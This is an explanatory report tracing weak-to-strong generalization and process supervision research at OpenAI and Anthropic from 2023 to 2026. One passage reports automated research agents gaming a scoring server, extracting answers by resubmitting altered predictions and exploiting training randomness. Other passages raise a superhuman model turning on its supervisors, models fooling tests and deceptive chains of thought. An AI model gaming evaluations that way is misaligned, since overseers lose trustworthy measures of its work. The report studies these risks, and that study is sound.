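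There is decent evidence that the confidence loss worked for the intended reason. Students trained with it copied fewer of their teachers' errors, and long training reduced their performance less. On language tasks with a large gap between the models, stopping training at the ideal moment, which requires knowing the correct answers, would have added about 15 points of PGR with plain fine-tuning but only about 5 with the confidence loss.

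Even with a PGR of nearly 80% on yes-or-no questions, the GPT-4 student performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on these tasks, according to Burns and colleagues in OpenAI's announcement. The confidence loss did not help with reward modelling. It also requires questions with only a few possible answers, because its rounding rule depends on how common each answer is. In the language tests, the rule rounded exactly half of each batch to yes.

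### Smaller steps and better preparation

Bootstrapping replaces one large gap between teacher and student with several smaller ones. A small model labels data for a slightly larger model, which labels data for a larger one still, and so on up to the final student. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the first teacher and the final student. This helped in chess, where plain fine-tuning handled small gaps but failed on large ones. The gains were small on the language tasks, and there were none in reward modelling, where a smaller gap hadn't made much difference.

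That result is rather discouraging for the Superalignment team, because its plan for an automated alignment researcher was a kind of bootstrapping. The experiment shows that a chain of small steps doesn't help if the individual steps don't work well. It does not refute the plan, since an automated researcher could invent new methods, whereas these models only passed labels along.

Generative fine-tuning was the one fix that helped in reward modelling. Before giving the student any labels, the researchers trained it to predict the text of the conversations and answers in the dataset, without telling it which answers raters had preferred. They hoped this would make the features relevant to the task more prominent inside the model. PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 points, even against a ceiling model that had been prepared the same way. Also stopping training at the best moment brought PGR to 30–40%,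 but finding that moment required the correct answers, so this was an estimate of what might be possible, not a usable method. Some of the answers in the data may also have come from people or stronger models, and the student could have learned from those.

The researchers also tried several standard techniques to stop a model from fitting bad labels too closely, but most helped little or not at all.

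### How the real problem differs

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that small models are imperfect stand-ins for human supervisors, and their most serious worry was imitation. Language models learn from human writing, and future ones will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say. Such a model could fit human labels perfectly by predicting the rater's answers, including the mistakes. The student models in the experiment had not learned to predict small models in this way, and the larger students copied their teachers' errors less than the smaller ones did.

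To test how much this mattered, the researchers made the teacher's judgments trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question stating whether the teacher thought the answer was correct. They then asked the student for its own answer. The average PGR for plain fine-tuning fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. With the confidence loss it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although it fell less on a few tasks. The test is extreme, because no rater writes the answer into the question. Still, it shows that the headline results depended on the student being bad at imitating the teacher, and a superhuman model may well be good at it.

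The kind of mistake matters as well as the number. In another test, the researchers compared sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. The student could learn the underlying pattern and do much better than its labels when the errors were random, but if the errors followed a rule that was easy to pick up, it learned that rule. Human errors often follow rules, as when raters are swayed by tidy comments in a program.

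The second difference is that GPT-4's training text almost certainly contained questions much like those in the language tests, along with the answers. Superhuman knowledge might never appear in any text, and could be harder to draw out. The researchers had some evidence against this worry from image recognition. AlexNet, a system from 2012, labelled photographs for a newer student model that had learned from images without labels. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, the student 64.2% and the ceiling model 74.9%, for a PGR of 41.5%.

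The experiments also did not include reinforcement learning. They measured how often a reward model picked the answer that people preferred from a fixed pair, not whether its scores would stay reliable when another model was trained against them. Leike acknowledged this gap in an essay on his blog, *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*. He also did not like relying on the method for tasks that nobody could check, which he called a "leap of faith on generalization". He wrote that a superhuman model would probably understand when people were taking that leap, and that this would be a natural point for it to turn on them. He preferred to use the method as a check. Developers could train a model another way, such as with AI systems helping human raters, and then compare its claims with those of a copy trained by weak-to-strong methods.

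A listener at the February talk raised a related concern, that the confidence loss encourages a model to put its own judgement ahead of its supervisor's. Burns answered that the supervisor would most naturally be a person, and that the aim was to convey that person's wishes to a more capable model. He thought the useful tasks were ones like telling whether a statement is true. His answer is convincing for questions of fact but weaker for preferences. If a model departs from what people say they want, it may have understood them better or it may be following some other goal, and people who cannot judge its behaviour would struggle to tell which.

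### How far it had got by May 2024

When OpenAI dissolved the team, the paper was five months old and the method was far from production. Its grade at OpenAI at that point is "studied". In February, Burns and Izmailov had said they were still looking for a satisfying solution for reward models, which would have mattered most for ChatGPT. They had mostly tested the method on short classification tasks and had not let the models write out a chain of thought before answering. Burns hoped the method would go from research to products within a few years, as human feedback had. On that timetable it was not late, but it needed several more years of support.

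The Superalignment team may already have been losing researchers before Leike and Sutskever resigned. The host of the February talk introduced Izmailov, the paper's second author, as having moved from that team to a new one, where he was working on reasoning. One transfer is little evidence of a wider pattern, but it happened before the resignations, so they cannot have caused it.

OpenAI had also tried to get people outside the company to take up the work. The code it released with the paper let anyone run the yes-or-no experiments, including those with the confidence loss, on public models. In the notes to the code, Adrien Ecoffet and four co-authors warned that it was "not well tested" and used somewhat different settings from the paper's, but said it gave similar results when the gap between models was large and the experimenter averaged over several runs. In his preview talk, Burns told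 academics that they could probably do much better than his team had, and that the experiments needed little compute and no background in alignment.

The money came through OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme run in partnership with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. It offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could get a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants did not need experience in alignment, and Burns said in the February talk that many thousands had applied.

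The grants covered other subjects too, including AI assistance for human raters and the study of models' internal workings. Burns had announced a separate prize fund of more than $2 million for the best work building on the weak-to-strong paper. OpenAI dropped the prizes and moved that money into the general programme, where work on weak-to-strong generalization competed with the other subjects for funding.

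## Weak-to-strong generalization after 2024

The July 2024 conference version of OpenAI's weak-to-strong paper is the company's last known public work on the method. A system card could mention the method in passing, and OpenAI's engineers could be using it without saying so.

The omission is most noticeable in *An Alien Mind*, the essay that Pachocki published as OpenAI's chief scientist in September 2026. He does not mention weak-to-strong generalization, though he calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment, because a model has to carry the values it learned in training over to situations that the training did not cover. He describes the two main kinds of alignment training in practical use. One rewards actions that a grader, usually another AI, judges to fit a written specification. The other relies on what the model absorbed from its original training text, to which developers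 may add text that encourages good behaviour. He writes that OpenAI invests in both, and that its main bet for checking the results is monitoring the model's chain of thought.

Four OpenAI job descriptions also suggest that weak-to-strong generalization is not a priority, since none of them mentions it. *Researcher, Alignment Oversight*, posted in May 2026, was for someone to work on supervising AI agents, on a team that had built systems for code review and for monitoring agents' actions. *Researcher, Alignment Science* covers honesty, including training models to confess their own failures. *Researcher, Safety Oversight* covers AI monitors that detect misuse and misalignment, and *Researcher, Alignment* covers new methods of scalable oversight. Each description includes only what a team wants from its next hire, so one omission alone would mean little.

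### The technique and the wider idea

OpenAI is still working on the wider problem of scalable oversight, which is how a weaker system can reliably supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, treats weak-to-strong generalization as one narrow question within that problem.

Weak-to-strong generalization requires training a stronger model on a weaker one's judgements, whereas a monitor can detect a stronger model's misbehaviour without being used to train it. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, the company runs monitors on its largest reinforcement learning runs and uses what they find to fix the training setup, but does not train models directly against a chain-of-thought monitor.

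Some of OpenAI's other work comes closer. The Alignment Oversight job included feeding signals from oversight back into training, and an AI grader decides what to reward in the first kind of training that Pachocki describes. If a model trained with a weaker grader ended up better than that grader, this would be weak-to-strong generalization under another name. But neither Pachocki nor the job description gives the relative strength of the two models or reports a test of whether the trained model outperformed its grader.

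OpenAI has also studied generalization through reinforcement learning. It reported on its alignment blog that rewarding a set of beneficial traits improved alignment more broadly. Like the Superalignment team's work, this experiment tested how far good behaviour spreads, but it did not use a weaker model's labels.

### Nine Claude agents take up the problem

The method reappeared at Anthropic in April 2026, when Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to a group of AI agents in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the five authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jan Leike, had also co-written the 2023 paper. The study, which came partly out of the Anthropic Fellows Program, mainly tested whether AI could do alignment research on its own. Weak-to-strong generalization suited this test because progress on it can be measured with a single score, the performance gap recovered (PGR).

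Anthropic also had a more ambitious reason for the choice. It suggested that if the agents found a method that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train AI systems to do research work that is hard to grade, such as planning a project. This closely resembles the Superalignment team's plan for an automated alignment researcher.

The models were small and public. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with about half a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with about four billion. Wen and colleagues prepared three datasets:

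- In chat preference, the model had to tell which of two answers people preferred.
- In math verification, it had to judge whether a solution was correct.
- In coding verification, it had to judge whether a program was correct.

Each dataset had an ordinary test and a test on different or harder material. In mathematics, for instance, the second test used problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American school competition.

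Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods on the chat data, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days and reached 0.97. Each agent had its own workspace but shared its findings and code with the others. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees.

The agents did better with a little direction than with none or a lot. Wen and colleagues gave each one a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human score. In earlier trials, a fixed sequence of research steps also made them less effective, because they could not run a quick, small experiment before committing to a long one.

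The comparison with people is a little unfair. Two researchers working eight hours a day would have put in 112 hours over the week, about a seventh of the agents' total. They were also adapting published methods, whereas the agents could invent their own. These differences make it hard to say how much better the agents are as researchers. They don't cast doubt on the improvement in PGR, but the way the agents got their scores is a bigger problem.

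### How the agents cheated

Wen and colleagues kept the correct answers out of the agents' workspaces. Agents could submit predictions any number of times to a remote server, which returned a PGR score each time. They found several ways to exploit this setup, none of which the researchers had predicted.

One trick was to extract answers from the server. An agent could submit its predictions, change one and submit again. If the score rose, the new answer was correct. The agents did this for the five test questions they were least sure about.

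The agents also took advantage of luck. Training involves random choices, so the same method produces a slightly different model each time. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model, kept the one with the best test score and used it to train the next generation.

Other tricks bypassed the teacher. In mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it. On the coding data, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. They also identified which programs came from the same AI model and which models tended to write correct ones.

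Anthropic said it had caught and disqualified these entries, but the figure of 0.97 is still somewhat doubtful, because even an agent that used no tricks could try hundreds of ideas and keep those that happened to suit the test. Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited scoring had essentially turned their test set into a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. Limiting submissions stopped the tricks only when the limit was very strict, at about ten over hundreds of hours of work.

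The results on the other two datasets are therefore more informative. Wen and colleagues took two of the agents' methods from the chat data and applied them to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the settings but not the methods. The best method scored 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, about twice the human baseline for coding. The other scored 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were poor for code. So the agents had found something that worked beyond the chat data, though how well it worked depended on the student's existing abilities.

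### A method for correcting the teacher

One of the agents' methods, EM Posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. It assumes that a weak teacher is more reliable on some questions than on others, and estimates which labels to trust.

1. The strong model gives its own opinion of each pair of answers before any training. The program asks with several differently worded prompts and puts the answers in both orders, then turns the results into a starting probability that answer A is better.
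2. The program estimates how reliable the teacher is on each question. It has no correct answers to check against, so it looks for the error rates that best explain the teacher's labels. Its clues include the teacher's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. It combines the strong model's opinion with the teacher's label to get a corrected probability.
4. The student trains on the corrected probabilities. The program then uses the student's new opinions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability and correct the labels again. It goes through this cycle twice.

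The third step uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If the teacher picks answer A, the formula is:

P(A is better) = p × h / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the strong model's starting probability for A, h is the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better, and f is the chance that it picks A when B is better.

Suppose the teacher chooses A, but the strong model gives A a 30% chance of being better. If the teacher is reliable on this sort of question, with h at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the corrected probability is 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, and the student learns that A is probably better. If the teacher is barely better than chance, with h at 0.55 and f at 0.45, the corrected probability is about 34%, and the student learns that B is probably better.

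The confidence loss of 2023 also let the student's predictions override the teacher's labels, but at any point in training it gave those predictions the same weight on every question, whereas EM Posterior sets the weight separately for each question. Both methods need a student whose own predictions are informative before it has any reliable labels.

### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

This requirement was a problem when Wen and colleagues tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial Anthropic model. They used the company's production training systems and a dataset of preferences about the helpfulness of chat answers. Their best configuration improved the result on held-out data by 0.5 points, which was within the noise.

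They traced the failure to the first step. On the production data, the strong model gave the two answers nearly equal probabilities, so its predictions were too weak to correct the labels. If the strong model starts with a 50% probability for A, even the barely reliable teacher's choice of A raises it to 55% under the formula, and the student learns the teacher's label whether or not it is correct.

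Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to elicit the model's knowledge. They tried only one method, and they had the model choose A or B without reasoning first. A better way of asking might have produced stronger preferences, but they had not tested this.

Accounts of the trial also differ on which method it used. Anthropic's summary describes it as a trial of the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeated this. In their own report, Wen and colleagues identify the method as EM Posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the record of 0.97. The record-setting method may therefore never have been tried in production.

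Still, the trial deserves more weight than the score of 0.97 in judging whether weak-to-strong generalization has become a practical safety method, because it used the kind of model and data that a laboratory would need the method for. It also repeated the failure that Burns and colleagues had with ChatGPT preference data in 2023. More than two years later, with two of the original authors involved, Anthropic got a large gain on a small public model but no measurable gain on its own model.

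Anthropic's experience weakens the argument that the method faded at OpenAI simply because its advocates left. At Anthropic the method had advocates, money and a team of agents, and it still did not reach production. The difficulty of the task would explain both outcomes. The departures may better explain why Anthropic was still trying in 2026 while OpenAI had apparently stopped.

### A weaker Claude trains a stronger one

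Anthropic's next study of automated researchers had a more encouraging result, but it did not test learning from weak labels. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour. These included deception, giving in to attempts to bypass safeguards, and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth).

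In the main experiments, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 trained small public models and received scores from public benchmarks. The rules forbade them to copy behaviour from a stronger model. For all ten problems, their top-ranked method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. On the seven problems for which 28 experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas, the agents' best methods beat the researchers' ideas, although the researchers had at most eight hours each and could not test and revise their proposals.

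The methods showed signs of an alignment tax. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but all ten scores are unlikely to have fallen by chance.

Chen and colleagues then set Claude Sonnet 5 to work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. That version had received some initial training on alignment-related data but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. Training on the best set, about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect score. Anthropic's full alignment training closed 72%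 of the gap in the released Opus 4.8.

Sonnet 5 directed the training of a stronger commercial model, Opus 4.8, and Anthropic presented the report as building on its earlier weak-to-strong experiment. But Sonnet 5 acted as a researcher rather than as the teacher in the 2023 sense, so the result doesn't show that weak-to-strong generalization works on a commercial model. Sonnet 5 proposed training data, and a separate test showed which proposals worked. The test was Petri, an open-source tool that uses AI to put a model through simulated conversations and grade its behaviour. If Sonnet 5 was wrong about what would make Opus 4.8 safer, a poor score could expose the mistake.

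A student in a weak-to-strong experiment has no such protection, because nothing during training shows which of the teacher's labels are wrong. The method is meant for tasks where people have no reliable test, but Chen and colleagues deliberately chose problems that existing tests could measure.

The two models were also much closer in ability than the GPT-2-level teacher and GPT-4 were in the 2023 experiments. Sonnet 5 scored 156 and Opus 4.8 scored 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of what models can do.

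The 65% figure also needs caution because Sonnet 5 was optimizing the same kind of score that Chen and colleagues used to judge the result. They also did not test whether the improvement would survive further reinforcement learning on other tasks. The study is good evidence that a slightly weaker AI can help align a stronger one when a reasonable test exists. If a future model learned to fool the test, the agent would select the training data that helped the model do so.

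### When a student can beat its teacher

Researchers outside the two companies have made more progress explaining the effect than applying it. Their main question is how a student model can learn something right from partly wrong answers.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, showed that weak-to-strong generalization does not require a model like GPT-4. They studied very simple neural networks with two layers. The first layer is random, and training adjusts only the second. A wider network, with more units in the first layer, can represent more complicated patterns. The teacher is narrow and is trained on correct answers, so all its errors come from its small size. The student is much wider but is trained only on the teacher's answers.

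The student outperforms its teacher if its training stops at the right time. A network of this kind learns broad patterns quickly and fine detail slowly. The teacher's errors are concentrated in the detail, so a student that stops training after learning the patterns but before learning the detail avoids many of them.

There is a limit to the gain. Suppose that an error of 0 means a perfect model and 1 means a model that has learned nothing. Then:

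student's error ≥ (teacher's error)²

A student's error could fall as low as 0.01 if its teacher's error is 0.1, but only to 0.81 if its teacher's error is 0.9. If the student could have learned the task perfectly from correct answers, it would recover at most 90% of the gap in the first case and 10% in the second. In this model, the method helps least when the teacher is weakest, which is also when people would have the greatest need for it.

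Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, showed that a student can get close to this limit on some tasks. Their calculation depends on a mathematical approximation that they did not prove for these networks, but it closely matched their simulations. They also found that the best time to stop training depends on the task, and when a task has several parts, the time that suits one may be too late for another. If part of the task is beyond the teacher's capacity, no stopping time gives the student more than a modest gain, because the student can filter out the teacher's noise but cannot recover what the teacher was unable to represent.

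Both obstacles would matter for supervising a superhuman model. A human supervisor would have no correct answers for finding the best time to stop training, and might also miss whole categories of error, for example in a program too complicated for anyone to follow.

The result does not directly limit what a language model can do, because the student in this theory starts out knowing nothing. GPT-4's earlier training may explain how it recovered most of the performance gap on some tasks in 2023, even with very weak teachers.

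Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, took a different approach and related the student's error to how much it disagrees with its teacher:

teacher's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ teacher's error + C√D

D measures the disagreement and C is a positive constant. If C is 1, the teacher's error is 0.30 and D is 0.04, the student's error can be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.50. If D is 0.0001 instead, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.31.

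Ordinary training reduces D, the student's disagreement with its supervisor, which also limits how much the student can improve. Disagreement alone doesn't guarantee improvement, because the same formula also allows the student to become much worse. The confidence loss and EM Posterior are both meant to keep the disagreements in which the student is probably right.

Other work also supports stopping training early. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) found that with plenty of data, a more complex type of network corrected its teacher's labels early in training but could lose the benefit later. Burns and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with reward models. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) pointed out, however, that earlier proofs had all given the student some advantage, such as greater capacity or early stopping. For a student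 with the same capacity and training rule as its teacher, it found that the number of new examples could determine whether the student kept more of the teacher's useful signal or more of its noise.

EleutherAI independently found the basic weak-to-strong effect across 21 language datasets, using a small Qwen model and Meta's Llama 3 8B. Most of its attempts to improve on plain training failed, and only a version of the confidence loss showed signs of helping consistently. These results support the 2023 finding and the impression that the method is hard to improve.

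Other researchers have replaced the weak model's labels with richer supervision. *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025) trained strong models on long chains of thought written by much weaker ones and reported substantially better reasoning. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), the weak model criticises the strong model's answer without having to solve the problem or give a final verdict. The researchers kept only the better criticisms and trained the strong model to behave as it did when given them. A supervisor may be able to spot something worth fixing in an answer even if they can't tell which of two answers is right.

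### Grades at the end of 2026

OpenAI gets no grade for weak-to-strong generalization, down from "studied" in May 2024. "Reversed" would be wrong because OpenAI still works on the broader problem of overseeing stronger models and has no known policy against the technique.

Anthropic's grade is "studied". The 2026 experiments were serious work on the method, but the company has not reported relying on it to train or check its models, and the one production trial it described did not succeed. Kirchner and Leike directly link this work to the original research, but their study appeared almost two years after Leike left OpenAI and does not show that Anthropic worked on the method throughout that time.

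Weak-to-strong generalization also counts as "studied" outside OpenAI, where research did not depend on the method's original advocates. Papers were still appearing in late 2026, including *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), on how to choose a weak supervisor. Calling the method "used" would require counting a broader practice. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* that developers increasingly use existing models to label data for more capable ones. This often resembles weak-to-strong training, but it is too general to show that anyone relies on a weak teacher to supervise a model they could not otherwise check.

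## Process supervision: the method and the case made for it in 2023

Process supervision had backers at OpenAI whose main interest was not safety. Hunter Lightman, who presented the work at OpenAI's online forum in July 2023, belonged to a group called MathGen that was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems. Leike and Sutskever were among his co-authors on *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which OpenAI released in May 2023 and which later appeared in a conference version (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). When OpenAI announced the results, it claimed that the method offered both better answers and safer models, but the experiment supports the first claim much more strongly than the second.

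### A right answer from a wrong step

The alternative to process supervision is outcome supervision, which gives a model feedback only on its final answer. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can provide this feedback at almost no cost. In 2023 there was no simple way to automate process supervision, so people had to read the model's working.

The two kinds of feedback conflict when bad reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Suppose a problem asks for 16/64 of 20, and a model writes this invented solution:

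| Step | What the model writes | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Multiply 20 by 16/64. | Correct | Correct |
| 2 | Cancel the 6 in 16 with the 6 in 64, which leaves 1/4. | Correct | Wrong |
| 3 | 20 × 1/4 = 5. | Correct | No label, because labelling stops at the first mistake |

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid and would also turn 13/35 into 1/5. Outcome supervision labels the whole solution correct, so a reward model trained on such labels may learn to give this method a high score. Process supervision labels the cancelling step as wrong.

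After training on many step labels, a process reward model can read a new solution and estimate the probability that each step is correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get a score for the whole solution:

solution score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If the model gives the three steps above probabilities of 0.99, 0.05 and 0.90, the solution scores about 0.04. A solution that correctly divides the top and bottom of the fraction by 16 might get 0.99, 0.97 and 0.98, for a score of 0.94. The process reward model would score the sound solution higher, whereas a program that checked only the final answer would rate the two equally.

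Multiplying the step scores gives a solution a low score if even one step is bad, but it also slightly penalizes long solutions. If every step has a 98% chance of being correct, a five-step solution scores 0.90 and a twenty-step solution scores 0.67. Using the lowest step score instead of the product made little difference in OpenAI's tests.

### DeepMind's earlier comparison

Six months before OpenAI's paper, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues had compared the two approaches at DeepMind in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They used grade-school word problems and a 70-billion-parameter language model. Besides counting wrong answers, they had people check the solutions with right answers for mistakes in reasoning.

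The two approaches produced similar numbers of right answers. A model trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of the problems wrong, against 22.3% for a model trained to imitate solutions written by people. Their reasoning differed more. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% from the outcome-trained model contained a mistake, compared with 11.4% from the imitation-trained model. These last two percentages are rough because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. The 19.8% would be about 8% if both annotators had to object and 32% if one objection was enough.

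In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The outcome-trained model correctly answered that he uses 12 masks every two days, but its reasoning included the statement that there are "2 days in a day".

Another result from Uesato and colleagues weakens the case for paying people to label steps. They trained a reward model only to predict whether the final answer would be right, yet its scores agreed with human step labels more often (85%) than with its own training labels (77%). They suspected that the model found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. If so, outcome supervision provides some of the benefit of process supervision without human step labels. They warned that this might be peculiar to mathematics, where faulty reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

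### OpenAI's experiment

Uesato and colleagues had trained their process reward model on fewer than 10,000 step labels. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected about 80 times as many and used much harder problems from MATH, a set of 12,500 high-school competition problems. They used 12,000 of these for training and kept 500 for testing.

The solutions came from a version of GPT-4 that had not yet been trained on human feedback. Lightman and colleagues trained it further on mathematical text, then fine-tuned it to put each step on its own line. Human labellers marked each step as positive if it was correct and made progress, neutral if it was correct but did not help, and negative otherwise. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution, which might have biased them towards one approach. Lightman told OpenAI's forum that the company ended up recruiting mathematics and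 physics PhD students for the work.

The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. OpenAI published it with the labels it had set aside, such as those used for quality control, for a total of nearly 1.1 million labels.

For the test, GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of the 500 problems. The process reward model scored each solution, and a program checked whether the highest-scoring one had the right final answer. Lightman and colleagues did the same with an outcome-supervised reward model, and also tried majority voting, which takes the most common answer. A smaller test used questions from recent American exams in calculus, physics and chemistry and from two mathematics competitions, with 100 solutions per question.

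| Way of choosing a solution | MATH (500 problems) | Recent exams (234 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Outcome-supervised reward model | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority voting | 69.6% | 61.3% |

On MATH, the process reward model got 391 problems right and the outcome-supervised model 362. The gap widened as the models had more solutions to choose from. A larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution, but it also contains more wrong ones that look convincing. On the easiest fifth of the problems, the outcome-supervised model did slightly worse with a larger pool, while the process reward model did not. The process reward model could also pick out rare correct solutions, such as one to a trigonometry problem that GPT-4 solved only about once in a thousand attempts.

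The exam results matter because some MATH problems had probably appeared in GPT-4's training text. The exams were too recent to have been included, and the process reward model still performed best on them.

### Why the step labels helped

The main comparison was not entirely fair, because the outcome-supervised model had trained on more than ten times as many solutions, chosen at random, while the process reward model had trained on solutions chosen for being hard to judge. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in which both kinds of reward model trained on the same solutions. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used the large process reward model to label the data for much smaller models. The teacher was stronger than the student, which is the reverse of weak-to-strong generalization.

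The small models trained on step labels still did clearly better. This was partly because of false positives, which are solutions that reach the right answer by bad reasoning, like the one with the cancelled digits. When the large model marked such solutions as wrong, outcome supervision improved but did not catch up.

Lightman and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to the more precise feedback. Most solutions to a hard problem contain a mistake somewhere, so a reward model learns little from a label that only marks the whole solution wrong. A step label shows where the mistake is. In the same experiment, a small number of step labels performed about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and process supervision did better only with more data. This may explain why DeepMind had found so little difference in final answers.

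### Choosing which solutions to label

OpenAI reduced the cost of labelling by selecting which solutions to give the labellers. A solution with an obvious mistake teaches a reward model little, so Lightman and colleagues looked for "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which their best process reward model rated highly even though the final answer was wrong. The model had therefore misjudged at least one step in each of them. They collected most of the data in ten rounds and retrained the model between rounds. Only about 14% of the labelled solutions reached the correct answer.

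Lightman and colleagues estimated that this selection, a form of active learning, made the data 2.6 times as efficient, so labelling 1,000 selected solutions was worth about as much as labelling 2,600 random ones. The estimate comes from the experiment with small models and artificial labels, because OpenAI could not afford to collect the human data twice. When they retrained the small selection model between rounds in that experiment, as the procedure required, the process became unstable and produced no improvement.

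The selection also depended on knowing the right answers. Lightman pointed out at the forum that people can label the steps of a proof even when there is no final answer to check, which is one of the method's main attractions. But without an answer key, it is harder to find the convincing wrong solutions that make labelling efficient.

Other researchers soon looked for ways to avoid human labels. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes a 2023 method called Math-Shepherd, which has a model continue from a step many times and rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. This is cheaper, but the step's label again depends on the final answer. In the example with 16/64, a model that continued from the cancelled fraction would usually reach 5, so the bad step would get a good rating.

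### What the experiment showed about safety

In its announcement, OpenAI argued that process supervision has benefits beyond accuracy, because rewarding a model for reasoning in ways that people approve of makes the reasoning easier to follow and the model better aligned.

Ought, a research organisation that was building AI tools for reasoning, had made the case for process supervision before the experiment. Its 2022 essay *Supervise process, not outcomes* called the method "safety by construction". Ought argued that developers who reward results have to measure them, and a capable enough system may find it easier to corrupt the measurement than to do the work. The system gains nothing from such tampering if developers instead reward each step for making sense in its own right. Ought also thought process supervision would be useful for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where the outcome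 arrives too late to train on.

Uesato and colleagues gave the more concrete example of an assistant trained to maximise users' satisfaction, which might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, a later rise in satisfaction does not add to its reward. The assistant might still influence people, but its training would not push it to do so.

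This is a good argument, but Lightman and colleagues did not test it. Their test counted any solution with the right final answer as a success, so one that reached it by cancelling digits would have passed. DeepMind's study is better evidence on this point because people checked the reasoning.

The process reward model only ranked solutions that GPT-4 had already written, and OpenAI did not train GPT-4 to reason in a way that people approved of. Even when Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4 to format its solutions, they chose examples by their correct final answers, without checking the steps. The announcement's claim that process supervision "directly trains the model to produce" approved reasoning was therefore misleading. Lightman and colleagues were clearer in the paper, where they called reinforcement learning a natural next step and said they had left it out deliberately.

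Ranking solutions does not change how the generator, the model that writes them, behaves, whereas reinforcement learning could teach it to make mistakes that the reward model misses. OpenAI's process reward model did miss some mistakes. It approved one solution in which GPT-4 had counted five ways of exchanging a ball when there were ten. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects more generally that a process reward model is itself learned, so a model in training can game it much as it can game any other reward model.

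DeepMind had tried the missing step on a small scale. Uesato and colleagues used a process reward model to choose the best of 96 candidates for each step, then trained the generator on the results. Wrong answers fell from 14.1% to 12.9%, while mistakes in the reasoning stayed at just under 4%. The generator showed no sign of gaming the reward model, but the training was brief. Using an outcome-supervised reward model to choose the best of 96 whole solutions instead worked about as well.

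Uesato and colleagues also warned that written steps may not represent a model's internal reasoning, particularly if the model has a reason to deceive. In that case, rewarding the steps could make the text more reassuring without making the model safer. This worry later shaped OpenAI's policy on its reasoning models' chains of thought.

### The negative alignment tax

Companies are less likely to adopt a safety method if it reduces performance, a loss known as an alignment tax. Process supervision had improved performance, which OpenAI called a negative alignment tax. If that held generally, companies would adopt the method for commercial reasons and get the safety benefits as a side effect. It would hardly need advocates, so it should have been the easiest of the Superalignment researchers' ideas for OpenAI to keep after they left.

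The experiment was almost entirely about mathematics, and Lightman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody knew how far the results would generalize. The exam test included 105 questions in physics and chemistry, but those also had definite answers. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that process reward models typically failed to generalize even to harder mathematics.

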